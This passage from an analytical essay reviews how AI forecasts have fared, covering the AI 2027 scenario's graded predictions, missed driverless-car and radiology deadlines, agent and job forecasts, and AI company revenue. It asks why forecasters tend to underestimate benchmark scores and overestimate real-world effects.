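In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a more detailed forecast in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human ability. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay was possible.

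The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts progress in 2025 at about 65 percent of the pace in the group's AI 2027 scenario. The best SWE-bench score in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, compared with a forecast of 85 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion, but its market value reached $500 billion four months later than forecast. Other reasonable ways of averaging the predictions put the overall pace anywhere from 58 to 84 percent of the scenario's.

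*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the group's estimate to between 70 and 90 percent in August 2026. By then revenue was well ahead of the scenario, which put the leading company's annual revenue rate at $38 billion in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's rate that month at about $65 billion. The scenario's largest errors were about people and governments. China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, and a poll showed no rise in public concern about AI.

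The forecasters assigned these grades themselves, but an outside count had similar results. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) found in April 2026 that 27 of 53 predictions had come true or were on schedule. Four were behind schedule, 13 were only starting to emerge, and nine were too early to test.

The group has moved its own dates in both directions. Its members came to expect slower progress during 2025, and by the end of the year Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an AI that would make a company's human programmers dispensable was late 2029. He moved it to mid-2028 a few months later, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The scenario, of which he was the main author, had proved too fast, but his late-2029 date overcorrected for that.

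### Driverless cars and radiologists

Executives made many of the best-known predictions that ran ahead of events, often about products their companies were developing:

| Forecaster | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin of Google, 2012 | Ordinary people will ride in driverless cars within five years | Google's sister company Waymo offered rides with an employee at the wheel in 2017, and opened a service without drivers to the public in Phoenix in 2020 |
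| Elon Musk of Tesla, 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the deadline |
| Ford, 2016 | A ride service in 2021 with cars that have no steering wheel | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint self-driving company in 2022 |
| Elon Musk, 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started a small service in Austin in 2025, with an employee in each car |

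Brin's forecast was off by only about three years, if service in one city counts. Musk's forecast of a million cars was much further off. The technology did eventually work, but it spread one city at a time. By April 2025, Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week.

A self-driving car needs a kind of reliability that most tests don't measure. A system that answers 97 percent of the questions on a benchmark has nearly mastered it, but a car that drives 99.99 percent of miles without a serious mistake still makes one every 10,000 miles, which is less than many Americans drive in a year. The United States has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, so even an impressive demonstration is weak evidence that a car is safer than a human driver.

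In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, told a Toronto audience that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it obvious that neural networks would outperform radiologists within five years, or possibly ten. His technical forecast was partly right. In 2020 a Google program read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists in a published comparison. But American hospitals did not stop hiring radiologists, and in 2025 American radiology training programmes offered a record number of places, about 1,200.

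Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, choose examinations and take legal responsibility for the result. Most of the programs regulators have approved look for only one or a few conditions. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

### Agents, jobs and profits

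Recent predictions about work have had a more mixed record. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. His prediction was much too early for consumer uses. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that web browsers with built-in agents struggled to attract users and Walmart was disappointed by a trial of shopping through ChatGPT. *AI 2027* had predicted that such assistants would struggle to become widely used.

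Agents that write software did far better. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's programming tool said that AI was writing practically all of the company's code. The same month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, estimated that the industry was six to twelve months from AI that does most of a software engineer's work from start to finish. By August, with about five months of that forecast left, Kokotajlo estimated that AI had doubled the speed of programming at the leading companies. He thinks the speed-up would be about twentyfold once AI no longer needed human programmers. Amodei's forecast has a few weeks left, but he seems to have expected this kind of AI too soon.

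Forecasts of mass unemployment have generally fared worse. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. Many readers took the figure as a forecast of unemployment, but the number of jobs grew by more than 20 million over the next twelve years. Frey and Osborne had estimated which jobs machines might technically be able to do, not how many people would lose them. Todd finds that AI has still had no large effect on employment or economic output, as he and most other forecasters expected in 2025. Amodei warned that year that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs in one to five years, and he could still prove right by 2030.

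AI companies' revenue has grown faster than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined yearly rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. But Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was too optimistic in a 2024 essay, which sketched a single company reaching a rate of $100 billion by mid-2026. A review of his predictions with the same main title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), found that revenue that spring was clearly behind his forecast.

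In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), however, only 37 percent of companies reported that AI had affected their operating profit at all, and the share had stopped growing. An earlier AI boom also disappointed IBM, its main seller. In 2013 IBM's chief executive hoped that Watson, which had won a television quiz, would earn $10 billion a year within ten years, but IBM sold most of Watson's health business in 2022.

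### Do people underestimate tests and overestimate effects?

This record suggests that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate what it will do in the world. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found some support for this pattern in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power, the number of research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. This is better evidence than a comparison between Steinhardt's contest and Musk's promises, because the same group answered both kinds of question over the same period.

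Kokotajlo's older forecasts fit a version of the rule. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviewed a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that write notes to themselves as they reason, and the approximate size of 2024's largest training run. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines, but neither happened to the extent he feared. Nardo argues that people can forecast technical progress by extending steady trends, but that politics and culture have no such trends.

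Revenue is an exception to this pattern, because it is a real-world effect and even AI Digest's enthusiasts underestimated it by almost half. Todd adds that most of the institute's panel expected people to use AI for 4 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 5.7 percent. Some tests are exceptions too, since forecasters overestimated AI's performance on SWE-bench and on the altered images in Steinhardt's contest.

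The number of people who have to change what they do may matter more. One team with one good system can set a benchmark record. Revenue can grow quickly if some customers, such as software companies, find AI useful enough to spend heavily on it. Radiologists would disappear only if nearly every hospital reorganised its work and regulators and insurers agreed. This would explain why forecasters were too slow about revenue and too fast about job losses, although nobody has tested the idea on a large set of forecasts.

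AI's ability to do real work can improve quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, tested AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as the professional's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026. This second result, about a year after the first, weakened the case that success on tests would not carry over to paid work. But freelance projects come with clear instructions and a finished product to judge, and many jobs lack both.

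The pattern also depends on whose forecasts are counted. Todd scored company leaders as slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. By his estimate, what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months. They have products to sell and investors to impress, but they also see unreleased models. Superforecasters and the public were the most pessimistic, and AI experts fell in between. Todd chose a period in which progress had sped up, which makes almost any cautious forecaster look bad. The same scoring in 2020, with Ford's and Musk's deadlines approaching, would have favoured the sceptics. Famous predictions are also a biased sample, as they are for hardware.

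The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, avoids that problem by grading all its forecasts. Of 69 made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. But the report chooses which events to predict, and a count of failures doesn't show whether events came later or earlier than predicted.

Accuracy on short-term forecasts has so far been little guide to who is right about when human-level AI will arrive. In AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as those who expected it later. Some people with long timelines also expect test scores to rise. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that aims to automate work, has argued that human-level AI is several decades away, while Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, had a median forecast of about 2031. Epoch AI attributes much of their disagreement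 to different views on how much can be inferred from benchmark scores about the work that remains.
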